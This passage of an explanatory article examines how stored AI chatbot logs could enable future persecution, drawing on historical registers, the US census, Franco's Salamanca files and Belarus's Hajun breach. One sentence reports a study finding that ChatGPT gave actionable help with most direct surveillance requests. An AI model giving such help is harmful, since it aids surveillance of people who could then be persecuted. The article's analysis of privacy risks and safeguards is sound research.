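# Stored AI chat logs and the risk of future persecution: the historical record and the safeguards

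## What is the worry about stored chat logs?

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude usually keep copies of users' conversations. Those copies can outlast the government and the laws in force when the conversations took place. A question about abortion pills or a complaint about the president may be lawful and of no interest to anyone when the user sends it. If the government or the law changes, it may interest the police years later, when the user can no longer take it back.

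The concern is older than AI. German occupiers used the Dutch population register to find Jews during the Second World War, and the Belarusian authorities have arrested people over messages they had sent to an opposition chatbot on Telegram. When the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, payroll and biometric databases from the previous twenty years suddenly looked dangerous to the people in them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued then that even if the data is secure and the present government is decent, laws and priorities may shift, or "an entirely new regime will take over and inherit that data".

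A *chat log* is the stored text of a person's exchanges with an AI system, along with the attached account and technical data. The *provider* is the company that runs the AI service and holds the logs. *Persecution* means severe harm that those in power do, or let others do, to people because of their identity, beliefs, associations or acts that were lawful at the time. It includes police arresting a woman over a lawful protest two years earlier, but not a jury convicting a murderer with the help of his chat log. *Political change* is any change of government, military occupation, law or enforcement that makes an earlier record dangerous to the person in it. Examples include a coup, a single statute passed by an elected parliament, and a prosecutor's decision to revive a law that nobody had enforced for decades.

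A chat log contains metadata as well as the content that the user and the chatbot wrote. Metadata is information about who wrote, when and from where, such as the account name, email address, payment card, times of use and IP address. In ordinary messaging, metadata is revealing by itself. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt what people write but not whom they write to or when, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025). A chatbot user's metadata reveals less about friends and contacts, because the other party is always the same machine. It is dangerous because it ties the content to a named person, although users often name themselves and other people in the content anyway.

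### How many people, and what they confide

OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the start of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Companies count users differently, and The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares their figures with estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. For May 2026, Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million (Google had announced 900 million) and Claude about 245 million. Adding these figures would count many people more than once, since many use more than one chatbot, but it is safe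 to say that the total is comfortably above a billion.

These people live under many kinds of government. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. A user in Cairo or Jakarta therefore has to consider at least two governments, their own and that of the provider's country. Users' logs also grow faster with time, since six months after signing up they were sending 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start.

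The best evidence on what people confide to chatbots comes from the United States. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots and one in ten have used them for emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a broader definition and found that 27 per cent of adult internet users had used a language model in the past six months for a personal or social purpose, including amusement. Of those, 39 per cent had told the AI things they would not tell other people, which is roughly one in ten of all American adults online.

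In the same group, 73 per cent called themselves open and honest with the AI, but only 31 per cent had much trust that their conversations were private. At least four in ten were therefore candid without much confidence in their privacy, so warnings alone probably won't keep dangerous material out of the logs. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked what people tell a chatbot and nobody else, respondents mentioned gender identity, doubts about their beliefs and "things I'm going through that nobody else knows". One wrote, "I tell AI that I'm bisexual", an admission that is evidence of a crime in some countries.

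Search engines have collected sensitive questions for decades, but AI chat logs can reveal more. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, plausibly argues that a search engine answers separate questions, whereas an assistant also receives the story around the question, asks for more and draws on earlier conversations. A search history might contain the name of a banned party, while a chat log might also contain the user's reasons for wanting to join it.

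### Five factors

How much should any of this trouble a particular person? One way to organise the question is to write the expected harm, meaning the average over all the ways the future might go, as a product:

*expected harm = change × survival × access × identification × severity*

Change is the chance that politics shifts in a way that makes the record dangerous. Survival is the chance that the record still exists when that happens, and access is the chance that the persecutor then obtains it. Identification is the chance that the persecutor uses it to single out the person, rightly or wrongly. Severity is how bad the consequences are. Each chance assumes that the earlier events have happened, so access means access by the government in power after the change, not today's.

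Suppose, for illustration, a 10 per cent chance of change, 50 per cent survival, 20 per cent access and 5 per cent identification. Multiplying these gives a user a 1 in 2,000 chance of suffering, which most people would ignore. Among a million users with the same odds, it comes to 500 people. Halving any one factor halves the total, and reducing any one to zero eliminates it, so a safeguard can be worth having even if it affects only one factor.

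Political change is the hardest to estimate. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the share of the world's population living in countries that are becoming more autocratic rose from 9 per cent in 2005 to 41 per cent in 2025. The share of countries is smaller, nearly a quarter by the institute's count, because some of them are very populous. Neither figure is a probability of persecution, since most people in a country that is losing its checks and balances will never be persecuted, and a stable democracy can still pass a law that makes old records dangerous to a minority. But the figures do make it hard to treat political change as a remote possibility.

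The risk also grows the longer a provider keeps a message. If the chance of a dangerous change is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one while the message is stored is about 26 per cent if the provider keeps it for thirty years, and less than 0.1 per cent if the provider deletes it after thirty days.

Whether a chat log survives depends mostly on the provider's choices, and a user who deletes a chat may not remove every copy. Companies keep backups, and Schneier warns that a government can obtain deleted data from them. The law professor Theodore Christakis (2026) adds in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that official preservation requests can defeat both deletion and temporary-chat settings. The underlying difficulty, he says, is that the retention, memory and personalisation that make a chatbot useful also make the resulting record searchable and open to disclosure.

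Christakis distinguishes four ways a conversation can leave the user's control. The provider may refer it to the police on its own initiative, the state may compel its disclosure, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain it, or a breach may expose it. Lawsuits add to the risk of persecution, even though few litigants are persecutors, because they put more copies in law firms' files, where somebody else can steal or seize them.

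When a government already has a name, as it would for a prominent person, it can search that person's accounts, phone and home, but as Schneier observes, it can do this to only a limited number of people. For most users the larger risk is mass searching, where officials start with the data and look for anyone who matches. In a separate article on chat logs, EFF describes police ordering search companies to identify everyone who typed a given phrase, and police could make the same kind of demand about a chatbot prompt. Language models may also make the logs cheap to read. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier warning that such models could cut the cost of mass surveillance and make it more effective, and reports that ChatGPT gave actionable help with 33 of 55 direct requests about surveillance.

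A search of stored chat logs can also wrongly identify people as dissidents, such as a novelist researching a bomb plot or a teenager using a parent's account. Schneier thinks an authoritarian government may not mind such errors, because people are more afraid when they know that innocent people get arrested.

The same words can lead to anything from a lost job to death, depending on who is in charge. EFF's examples of sensitive prompts include "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest".

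The product leaves out two things. The first is self-censorship. People who fear the log may stop asking for help they need, which harms them even if no one is ever persecuted. The second is that a persecutor might have found some of the victims without the logs, through neighbours or tax files, for example. Strictly, only the harm that would not have happened without a chat log should be attributed to it.

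### Why the factors move together

Estimating each factor from present conditions and multiplying would understate the danger, because a government that wants the logs can also change the law that protects them. Suppose that today's authorities would have a 2 per cent chance of obtaining a given user's log, and that a hostile successor, having rewritten the rules, would have a 60 per cent chance. Using today's figure would then make the danger look thirty times smaller than it is.

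An ordinary law can change several factors at once, without a coup. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, passed in late 2016, required internet companies to store a record of every website their users visited, and almost 50 government departments could consult those records without a judge's approval, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). The Act thus increased both the survival of records and government access to them. Human Rights Watch was more worried about future governments that might inherit such laws than about the government that passed them.

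The chance of being identified and the severity of punishment can rise together, since a regime set on persecuting a group will pay for search tools and impose longer sentences. The risk also varies widely between people. Those with the most dangerous material in their logs tend to be the people a persecutor is looking for, so the average risk can be small even when a few people face a large one.

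A provider that saw a hostile government coming could delete its logs or move them abroad, but it seems unwise to count on a provider having that foresight or being willing to act before a court order forbids it. Earlier deletion is more reliable, because a law passed in 2035 cannot bring back a message that the provider erased from its systems and backups in 2030.

### Three adversaries

The most likely adversary is probably a government that uses lawful orders under changed law, because it can rely mostly on existing procedures. Newsday reported in 2026 that police had already begun to request chat logs in their investigations. After a political change, the authorities would send the same forms to the same legal departments, but for different offences. The provider can still contest a demand or publish how many it receives. It can also refuse a government whose courts cannot enforce orders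 against it, though it may then lose access to that country's market.

A regime that seizes or coerces the provider can bypass the courts. It can threaten staff, install its own managers, or take the servers and any encryption keys the company holds. It can also turn off automatic deletion as soon as it takes control, so that the logs accumulate. The line between coercion and cooperation is blurry in more than one kind of state. Schneier's examples of companies sharing data with governments include Chinese firms and Verizon, the American telephone company, which gave calling records to the National Security Agency after the attacks of September 2001.

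Criminals, foreign intelligence services or employees with a grudge may steal or leak chat logs. Christakis lists incidents that have already exposed chatbot conversations, including open databases and leaks through sharing features. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) adds side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers private data from a system's indirect traces, and notes that memory features expose more data to attack. Deleting the original logs does not remove stolen copies. Once copies circulate, a government that comes to power twenty years later can collect them, and they can expose an exile to a regime that has no authority over the provider.

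The four safeguards under discussion act on different parts of the product, and they differ in which of these adversaries they can stop.

| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | How | Adversaries it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access rules | Access | A statute or court forbids or narrows the demand | A government that still obeys its courts |
| Retention limits | Survival | The provider deletes the log after a set period | All three, for whatever is already gone |
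| On-device processing | Survival and access | The model runs on the user's phone or computer and the provider gets no copy | All three at the provider, but not someone who takes the device |
| Encryption | Access to readable text | The provider holds text that it has no key to read | All three, as long as the keys stay out of reach |

None of them lowers the chance of political change or makes the punishment milder. Identification depends a good deal on linkability, which is how easily somebody can tie a record to a named person. An account without a real name or a payment card is harder to trace, unless its owner mentions identifying details in the chats, such as their street, their employer or a family wedding.

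## How were paper registers and membership lists turned against the people in them?

Persecutors in the twentieth century often used lists that others had made for another purpose. Much of what historians know about the official lists comes from the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson. Their paper *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) describes ten cases in which officials misused population data in connection with major human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that invited misuse. Six are from the Holocaust, and the others include the removal of Native Americans in the nineteenth century and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

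### Totals, neighbourhood counts and names

Seltzer and Anderson classify population data by how closely they identify individuals. *Macrodata* are totals for a country, a province or a large city. A government can use them for propaganda and broad planning, but the police cannot use them to find a particular person.

*Mesodata* are counts for areas small enough that officials can use the counts in the field. A raiding party may need only the number of people from a minority in a village, but in a large city it would need figures for each district or block.

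*Microdata* are records of individuals that list a name, address or identity number alongside something that marks the person as a member of a group. Officials can use them to write an arrest list, summon people by post and check afterwards who is missing.

Besides categories of data, Seltzer and Anderson include the staff and expertise of the statistical office. A persecutor may need someone who knows how the files work as much as it needs the files.

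Confidentiality laws usually cover only microdata (individual records). Statistical offices routinely publish macrodata (aggregate figures), and for a long time most of them published neighbourhood counts just as routinely.

The distinction applies fairly well to chat logs. If a provider publishes the share of its users who ask about their health, that is macrodata. A count of prompts about abortion in each postcode would be mesodata, which police could use to decide where to send officers without knowing any names. The log itself, with its account name and payment card, is microdata.

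### The Dutch population register

Unlike a census, which counts everybody at one moment, a population register is a running file of residents and their current addresses, which clerks update when someone moves, marries or dies. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch Central Bureau of Statistics, reported good progress on a new register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He wanted it to simplify municipal administration and improve social research, and it also recorded each person's religion.

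German troops occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teaching, the occupiers supervised the country with only about 2,000 officials, so Dutch civil servants had to do most of the paperwork. J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, adapted quickly, and by early 1941 he had used the general system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. Seltzer and Anderson think professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism explain his conduct better than ideology does.

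The occupiers decided who counted as a Jew by the religion of a person's grandparents, so they needed more information than the religion already on the cards. On 3 February 1941 the Dutch authorities announced, on German orders, that all Jews and part-Jews had to register with their municipality. According to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, almost all of them did, because they had no idea what lay ahead. By August officials had recorded 160,820 registrations, counting 140,552 people as Jews, 14,549 as half-Jews and 5,719 as quarter-Jews.

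Municipal clerks entered each person's answer on the card the population register already held for them. They then attached a tab to the card so that anyone could pick it out of a drawer. The tab was marked J for a Jew or B for "bastard Jew", the occupiers' term for someone of part-Jewish descent. Each person received a certificate, and the municipality forwarded the registration to the national register in The Hague.

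Friedrich Wimmer, the SS officer in charge of the programme, valued the link between the central register and the municipal books because it let officials track changes of address. The central register stayed current as long as people kept reporting their moves to the town hall, as they always had, whereas a separate list of Jews would have gone out of date.

Officials also stamped a J on the identity cards of registered Jews. Any Dutch policeman or German guard could then stop people in the street and tell from their cards whether they were Jewish, which made it very hard to escape by simply leaving home.

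The occupiers used data on Dutch Jews at all three of Seltzer and Anderson's levels. In May 1941, Amsterdam's statistics office mapped where the city's Jews lived, after municipal officials had counted them during the planning of a ghetto. The national total, rounded to 160,800, appeared in the protocol of the January 1942 Wannsee Conference, where German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. The occupiers used the individual records for the deportations.

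The registration also covered more people than the occupiers were ready to deport. At Wannsee, officials decided to exempt, for the time being, people with one Jewish grandparent and many of those with two. These people were still on file, so the occupiers could have deported them later without a new registration.

In April 1941 the occupiers founded a Central Office for Jewish Emigration, whose actual purpose was to remove Jews from the country. Using the data on the 140,000 people registered as full Jews, they deported 107,000, of whom about 102,000 were murdered. The toll was much higher than elsewhere in Western Europe, though historians disagree about how much of the difference was due to the register.

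### The United States census

The United States census became dangerous under the country's own elected government, without a foreign occupation. Congress lifted the protection on census records after the head of the Census Bureau asked it to.

Americans' census answers appeared to be well protected. Anderson and Seltzer explain in *Discussion* that under the census law of 1929, the bureau could use people's answers only for statistics, only its sworn employees could see them, and nobody could use them "to the detriment of the person" concerned. A year later the bureau refused to give the Labor Department the names and addresses of women living in Rochester, New York, and the Attorney General upheld the refusal. The 1940 census asked Americans for their race, and they had a printed promise that their answers "Cannot Be Used for Purposes of Taxation, Regulation, or Investigation", according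 to the Foothills Genealogical Society's *1940 US Census*.

In late 1939, before the United States was at war, the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed giving themselves access to individual census records. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation, complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests, including one about a Japanese American. The census director, William Lane Austin, fought the proposal, and the administration dropped it early in 1940 because people might not answer the coming census and it was an election year.

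After the election the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to open the records within days of taking office. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) reports that a bill to open them passed the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in a House committee that was suspicious of it. So the law held for about two years, mostly because particular officials and legislators defended it.

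Meanwhile, the administration had realized that census counts might be useful too. In November 1941, three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter asked for the census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" (quoted in Anderson and Seltzer 2023, *Before Pearl Harbor*). He pointed out that the data already existed and that district offices were wasting effort by compiling their own.

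The bureau published its first special tables on Japanese Americans two days after the attack. In January 1942 it gave figures for census tracts, small divisions of a city or county, to the military. It later supplied maps showing the number of Japanese Americans on each block. From late February one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, worked in San Francisco to help the army plan the removals. In March Capt telegraphed him not to let himself be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

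None of these tables named anyone, and the bureau could argue that it had kept to the law. But Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, told the Los Angeles news site LAist for its article *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the bureau could still point the army to blocks where it was much more likely to find Japanese Americans. When the target is everyone of a certain ancestry, and many of them live close together, soldiers can go to those blocks and identify people there.

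When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, about 113,000 people of Japanese ancestry were living in California, Washington and Oregon, and two-thirds of them were American citizens. Within a year all of them were gone from those states, according to *The Relocation Program*, the official account by the War Relocation Authority, which ran the camps.

Capt still wanted to release names. He asked for an executive order but did not get one, and the budget director kept the repeal out of the administration's draft of a new war powers bill. In February 1942 Capt got the repeal added to the bill as an amendment through a House committee. The New York Times reported at the time that officials expected the data to help in "mopping up" people who had eluded the evacuation orders.

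The Second War Powers Act became law in late March 1942. Section 1402 allowed the Commerce Department, which included the Census Bureau, to give any record to any government agency whose head asked for it in writing for use in the war. It applied to records "now or hereafter in the possession of" the department, so it covered the answers people had given to the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality. They had no way to withdraw those answers.

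For decades the Census Bureau said it had never handed over individual records of Japanese Americans. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson wrote that no definitive evidence contradicted this claim. A few years later they found such evidence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk.

On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau released them seven days later, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007). The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the list also gave addresses, ages, sex, citizenship status and occupations.

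The stated reason was a threat to President Roosevelt. A man on a train to an internment camp had reportedly told another passenger that they ought to have the guts to kill the president. By the time of the request, the remark was 17 months old and the man was in hospital with schizophrenia. The release was legal, but it is hard to defend handing over a list of every person of Japanese ancestry in the capital because of one patient's remark on the other side of the country.

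Seltzer thinks that a bureaucracy could answer a request like this in seven days only if it had done this sort of thing before. Anderson and Seltzer count at least 31 requests for confidential data on businesses in roughly the first three months after Roosevelt issued the regulations. Once, the Commerce Department arranged to send the Treasury lists of shops before the Treasury Secretary had signed the letter that the rules required. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Anderson and Seltzer also welcome an admission by Charles Louis Kincannon, a former census director, that the archives contain evidence of wartime releases of individual records on people as well as firms.

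The evidence for 1942 points mainly to block counts and Dedrick's expertise, and it doesn't establish that census names drove the removals. Names may have helped to catch stragglers, and the National Archives' *Asian American and Pacific Islander Records* states that individual-level data aided the forced removal and detention. But the only release of Japanese Americans' names that Anderson and Seltzer had traced by 2007 covered the Washington area, and it came after Japanese Americans had been removed from the west coast.

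The surviving files probably understate what happened, because officials who disliked a disclosure had reasons to keep it quiet. In 1958 Peyton Stapp, a government statistician, wanted to object by telephone to the forced release of company records, since "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". He was trying to protect public trust in statistics. Anderson and Seltzer argue that such secrecy made later officials forget the breaches.

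Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the stricter law of 1929 applied again. That law still did not restrict counts for small areas. After the attacks of September 2001, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code, again legally. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd".

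### The seized papers at Salamanca

Parties, trade unions and Masonic lodges also keep lists, and these can be more incriminating than a government's. A census may record a person's ancestry or religion, but a party's dues book records that they chose to join, when they joined and whether they kept paying.

During the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, General Francisco Franco's forces seized membership rolls, minutes and letters as they advanced. In April 1938 his government set up a State Delegation for the Recovery of Documents in Salamanca to collect and sort them. Its teams followed the army into Barcelona in January 1939 and sent the papers they found there to Salamanca by rail. Clerks made out a card for each person they found in the papers, with a reference to the document. The index grew to about three million cards. Courts and police offices could write to Salamanca to ask about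 somebody's past, and staff there would look up the name.

The index combined thousands of scattered lists into one. A roll in a union hall in Valencia was of little use to a policeman in Seville who didn't know it existed. Once its names were in the index, he could discover a man's union membership by looking up his name.

The Law of Political Responsibilities, which Franco signed in February 1939, allowed courts to punish people for much of what this material recorded. It outlawed the parties of the left and the Masonic lodges, among others, and covered conduct as far back as 1 October 1934. Someone who had joined the Socialist Party in 1935, when it was a legal party with seats in parliament, and who still belonged when the war broke out, could lose their job, their right to live in their home town and their property. The law exempted ordinary union members, but not union leaders. Courts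 could also collect fines from the estates of people who had died.

A second law, in March 1940, made Freemasonry and communism crimes in themselves, and a special tribunal tried the cases using the Salamanca files. Officials opened files on tens of thousands of suspected Masons, several times the number of Masons in Spain at any one time in the years before the war. Gathering every mention of a name in one place made it easier to find real members, but also to suspect people who had merely corresponded with one.

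Of these cases, Spain's most closely matches the worry about chat logs. The members had done something lawful, an organisation they trusted had recorded it, and a new government then seized the record and made it an offence retroactively. After Franco's death, people who had served the Spanish Republic used documents from the archive in Salamanca to prove their service and claim pensions.

### The German police lists

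The German lists of homosexual men were police records from the start. Paragraph 175 of the German criminal code had made sex between men an offence since the 1870s, and the Berlin police had run a section for such cases since the 1880s. But the courts required proof of an act resembling intercourse. In the 1920s the Berlin police mostly tolerated the city's gay bars and used what they knew about the customers partly to investigate blackmail, whose victims were often homosexual men. A man could therefore be on a list without having been convicted or having any prospect of conviction.

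The Nazis took power in 1933. In October 1934 the Gestapo, their secret police, ordered police forces across Germany to send in lists of men known to have been homosexually active. From September 1935 a new version of Paragraph 175 criminalized almost any sexual contact between men. In 1936 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, created a Reich Central Office for the Combating of Homosexuality and Abortion, which kept a national card index.

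Convictions rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1934 to more than 8,000 in 1938. Over the whole Nazi period the courts convicted roughly 50,000 men, and the authorities sent between 5,000 and 15,000 to concentration camps. The old lists account for only some of these. Neighbours denounced people, and the police forced those they arrested to name others, so a list of a few hundred men could lead to many more who were not on it.

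The files could still harm the men in them after the regime fell. West Germany, though a democracy, kept the 1935 wording of the paragraph until 1969 and went on prosecuting homosexual men under it.

### From ordinary record to target list

These histories follow roughly the same course. People collect information for an ordinary purpose and bring it together in one place, where it can be used to find out where someone lives. Then the rules change, and officials use the information for something else. Some cases fit this pattern more closely than others, and those differences matter for judging newer records.

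The records in the Netherlands, the United States and the Spanish parties and unions were made for ordinary purposes, though those in the German police stations were less so. Some dangerous lists had a harmful purpose from the start. In the 1830s the US War Department took censuses of the Choctaw, Creek and Cherokee in connection with their forced expulsion from the land east of the Mississippi. A rule against reuse would not have protected them, because the censuses were used for their original purpose.

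Often the records were scattered until the persecutors collected them. The Gestapo called in local police lists, Franco's officials took papers to Salamanca, and Dutch municipalities forwarded their registrations to The Hague under the occupation. Scattering records therefore slows down a government that is prepared to collect them and makes its work harder, but does not stop it. A large chatbot provider already holds the conversations of millions of people in one searchable system, so a persecutor could skip most of this work.

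Authorities can use an address to find and arrest someone, but addresses go out of date. The American census was nearly two years old when the removal of Japanese Americans began, while the Dutch population register was updated as people moved. A chat account is more like the Dutch register because the provider may receive a current IP address each time the user logs in. An IP address often gives a rough location, and an internet company can often match it to a subscriber.

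The rules changed in a different way each time. An occupier issued orders in the Netherlands, Congress suspended a promise of confidentiality in the United States, Franco made an offence retroactive, and the Nazis broadened an existing one. Only the Dutch case involved a foreign army. In the American case, the officials responsible for the records pushed for the change, which is a reason not to rely on the holder of the data to resist.

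The danger from a register can last for decades, as it did in Rwanda. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used a population register to fix people as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose, so that it could favour the Tutsi. The Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, but the register and its identity cards stayed in use after independence in 1962. By 1994 local offices were sending the capital monthly reports and annual lists of the population by ethnicity, and the organisers of the genocide used information from the system to plan and carry out the killing of Tutsi. Seltzer and Anderson noted in 2001 that researchers had yet to work out the system's exact role.

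Persecutors also switch to a better source when they have one. Soviet officials used individual census records to target minorities for forced migration, but by the 1937 census Stalin seems to have relied on other systems for names and used the census mainly to evaluate his policies. Closing one set of records helps less if another set with the same information stays open.

Seltzer and Anderson think the surest defence is not to gather or keep data that tie a person to a vulnerable group. The Dutch removed religion from their register soon after the war, and a French law of 1978 restricted the computer storage of data on race, opinions, religion and union membership. It is hard to know in advance which facts will become dangerous. Persecutors have usually targeted people by race, religion or mother tongue, but they have also targeted city dwellers, people with advanced education and even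 everyone who could read. Religion is also harder to remove from a chat log than from a form, because the log has no separate field for it and a user may mention it while asking about a recipe.

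## How have digital records and message logs been used in the same way?

Courts in Belarus and Türkiye have convicted people because they appeared in a messaging service's stored data. In both countries, the security services obtained the data first and then investigated the users. Belarus has also imprisoned people over old money transfers. In Afghanistan, the Taliban inherited the previous government's biometric databases, though there is less evidence of what they did with the data.

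### Belaruski Hajun

The blogger Anton Matolka founded Belaruski Hajun in early 2022 to track Russian and Belarusian troops in Belarus, from which Russia was about to invade Ukraine. People sent in photos, videos and sightings through a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, and the project published what it learned on a channel with about 345,000 subscribers. The chatbot, an automated account that did not use AI, passed messages to human editors, who sometimes wrote back with questions.

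Justice for Journalists' *Belarusian Hajun* reports that on the morning of 5 February 2025, an account thought to belong to an officer of the Interior Ministry's organised-crime department entered a private chat for the editors and extracted messages. Matolka admitted the breach that day. Pozirk's *Biełaruski Hajun reports data breach* records that he said he did not know what data the intruder could have exported, and that he warned everyone who had written in that they might face persecution. According to these reports, the security forces got into an account that could already read the messages, so they did not need to break Telegram's encryption or send the company a legal demand.

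The first arrests became known two days later, and the project shut down. Within four days of the breach, BySol, a fund that helps Belarusians escape, had received 150 evacuation requests, according to Pozirk's *BySol reports soaring evacuation requests after opposition chat data breach*.

One of those who stayed was Kiryl, a 31-year-old from the town of Maladziečna who worked for the local water company. He told his story to the newspaper Nasha Niva for *What is the court's logic in the Hayun case?* While driving from Minsk, he passed several kilometres of military vehicles, took a photo and sent it to the bot. About a day later he saw more and did the same. Including his answers to the editors' questions, he sent 37 messages. He cleared the exchange from his phone when the person replying reminded him to, and then forgot about it.

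When Kiryl read about the breach, he assumed he was safe because his phone was clean. He deleted one of his Telegram accounts just in case. Police came for him on 6 May 2025 and found no trace of the bot on his phone, but they already had the project's copy of the whole exchange. In October a court sentenced him to four years in a penal settlement. His appeal failed, and he fled the country.

Kiryl's case file included a screenshot showing a total of tens of thousands of messages. Investigators had grouped the senders by how many messages they had written (up to 500, up to 1,000, and more than 1,000) and used the groups to decide whom to detain. Punishments were still inconsistent. The court treated everything Kiryl sent within 24 hours as one episode, which gave him two episodes, and he says that others with seven or eight were allowed to serve their sentences at home.

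The security forces have been slow to act. Euroradio's *Suffered for supporting Ukraine* (2026) reports that they visited the home of Andrei Yegorov, from the town of Yelsk, three years after he had last contacted the project.

Viasna, a Belarusian human rights group, keeps the main count of victims. The Kyiv Independent reported that in autumn 2025 Viasna had verified at least 88 people in custody. By February 2026, at least 183 people had been detained or convicted, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. In early December 2026, Charter 97's *В Беларуси продолжают судить по «делу Гаюна»* (2026) cited Viasna's latest figures of at least 237 people convicted out of 242 confirmed defendants.

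The true number is certainly higher. Reform.news' *Viasna Has Information On 234 Confirmed Convictions In The "Hajun Case"* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry had added 526 people convicted of "facilitating extremist activities" to its public list since the start of the year, and the overwhelming majority were defendants in this case. Even a bare majority would be more than 263 people added in 2026 alone.

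Most defendants have been sentenced to restricted freedom at home, though some have gone to prison. The authorities have also told some people to make "charitable contributions" to state institutions to avoid a criminal case.

Not everyone in this case did something lawful that later became a crime. A Minsk court declared the Hajun channel extremist on 18 March 2022, so anyone who wrote to it after that was already taking a legal risk. Many governments would also punish civilians for reporting on the movements of an ally's troops in wartime. But the Belarusian courts also punished opinions. In a judgment quoted by the Belarusian rights groups Dissidentby and Human Constanta (2025), the court counted "expressing disagreement with the special military operation" as part of the defendant's criminal intent.

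For chat logs, the case is better evidence of how governments can gain access to records and identify people than of how changing laws can put people at risk. The government obtained a log that its owners meant to keep from it, and the log was detailed enough to convict people whose own devices held no evidence.

The Belarusian authorities have used other opposition chatbots in a similar way. Peramoha ("Victory") let people register their willingness to join future protests. Dissidentby and Human Constanta count at least 39 people detained for registering, and say most users had only pressed the start button. They also describe officers opening such bots on detainees' phones to create evidence of contact, and security agencies building copies of real bots to collect users' data. After the Hajun breach, a bot appeared that offered urgent evacuation to people who had written to the project.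 BySol believes the security forces made it, according to Nasha Niva's *"Bysol" warns about a fake bot impersonating an evacuation service*.

### Donations that became crimes

The prosecutions of donors in Belarus involve payment records rather than messages, but they are much clearer examples of an old record becoming dangerous. After 2021 the authorities began to label many civic groups, news outlets and aid funds "extremist formations". They then searched the records for donors, including those who had given money before the label existed.

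Aliaksandr Ziyazetdinau, an IT specialist, donated 0.2 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the opposition group BYPOL in May 2021. The authorities declared BYPOL extremist that November, and in 2022 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for the donation. They later reclassified BYPOL as a terrorist organisation and opened a second case against him over the same donation. In 2024 a court gave him nine more years, according to Dissidentby and Human Constanta. Reform.news' *Human Rights Defenders Report Number of People Convicted Over Donations in Belarus* gives the sentence as nine years in total.

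Another donor tried to send 16.17 US dollars to the Kastuś Kalinoŭski Regiment, a unit of Belarusian volunteers in the Ukrainian army. Her bank blocked the payment and returned the money. She argued in court that nobody had declared the regiment extremist when she made the transfer. The judges replied that information on the internet had already shown the regiment's "destructive nature", and they sentenced her to three years. On that reasoning, a donor would have to predict which organisations the government will ban.

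Euroradio's *More than 150 people convicted in Belarus for donations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Viasna knew of at least 159 people convicted over donations, 44 of them for donations supporting Ukraine. The figure does not separate those who gave before the label from those who gave after it, and it leaves out the hundreds who paid to avoid a trial. The Belarusian security service, still called the KGB, typically summons donors and presses them to admit guilt and pay ten times what they gave, though some who paid have gone to prison anyway.

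The authorities can easily trace domestic bank transfers, a human rights specialist told EUAA, so donors have moved to foreign payment systems and cryptocurrency. Ziyazetdinau's case shows that using cryptocurrency does not guarantee safety. The authorities have treated social media in the same way as payments, and in many cases have punished people for sharing posts from sites that had not yet been declared extremist. Each addition to the official list of extremist materials can turn some ordinary old posts into evidence, and the list grew from 128 entries in 2020 to 1,846 by 2025, according to Dissidentby and Human Constanta.

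### ByLock

Turkish courts came to treat use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as proof that a person belonged to a terrorist organisation. The organisation was the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish preacher who lived in the United States. For decades many Turks had seen it as a religious community. It had schools, a bank and followers throughout the civil service. A Turkish court had cleared Gülen of leading a terrorist organisation in a judgment that became final in 2008.

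Relations between Gülen's followers and the Turkish government broke down after 2013. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, bombed parliament and fired on demonstrators. More than 250 people died, by the government's figures. The government blamed Gülen's followers and declared a state of emergency.

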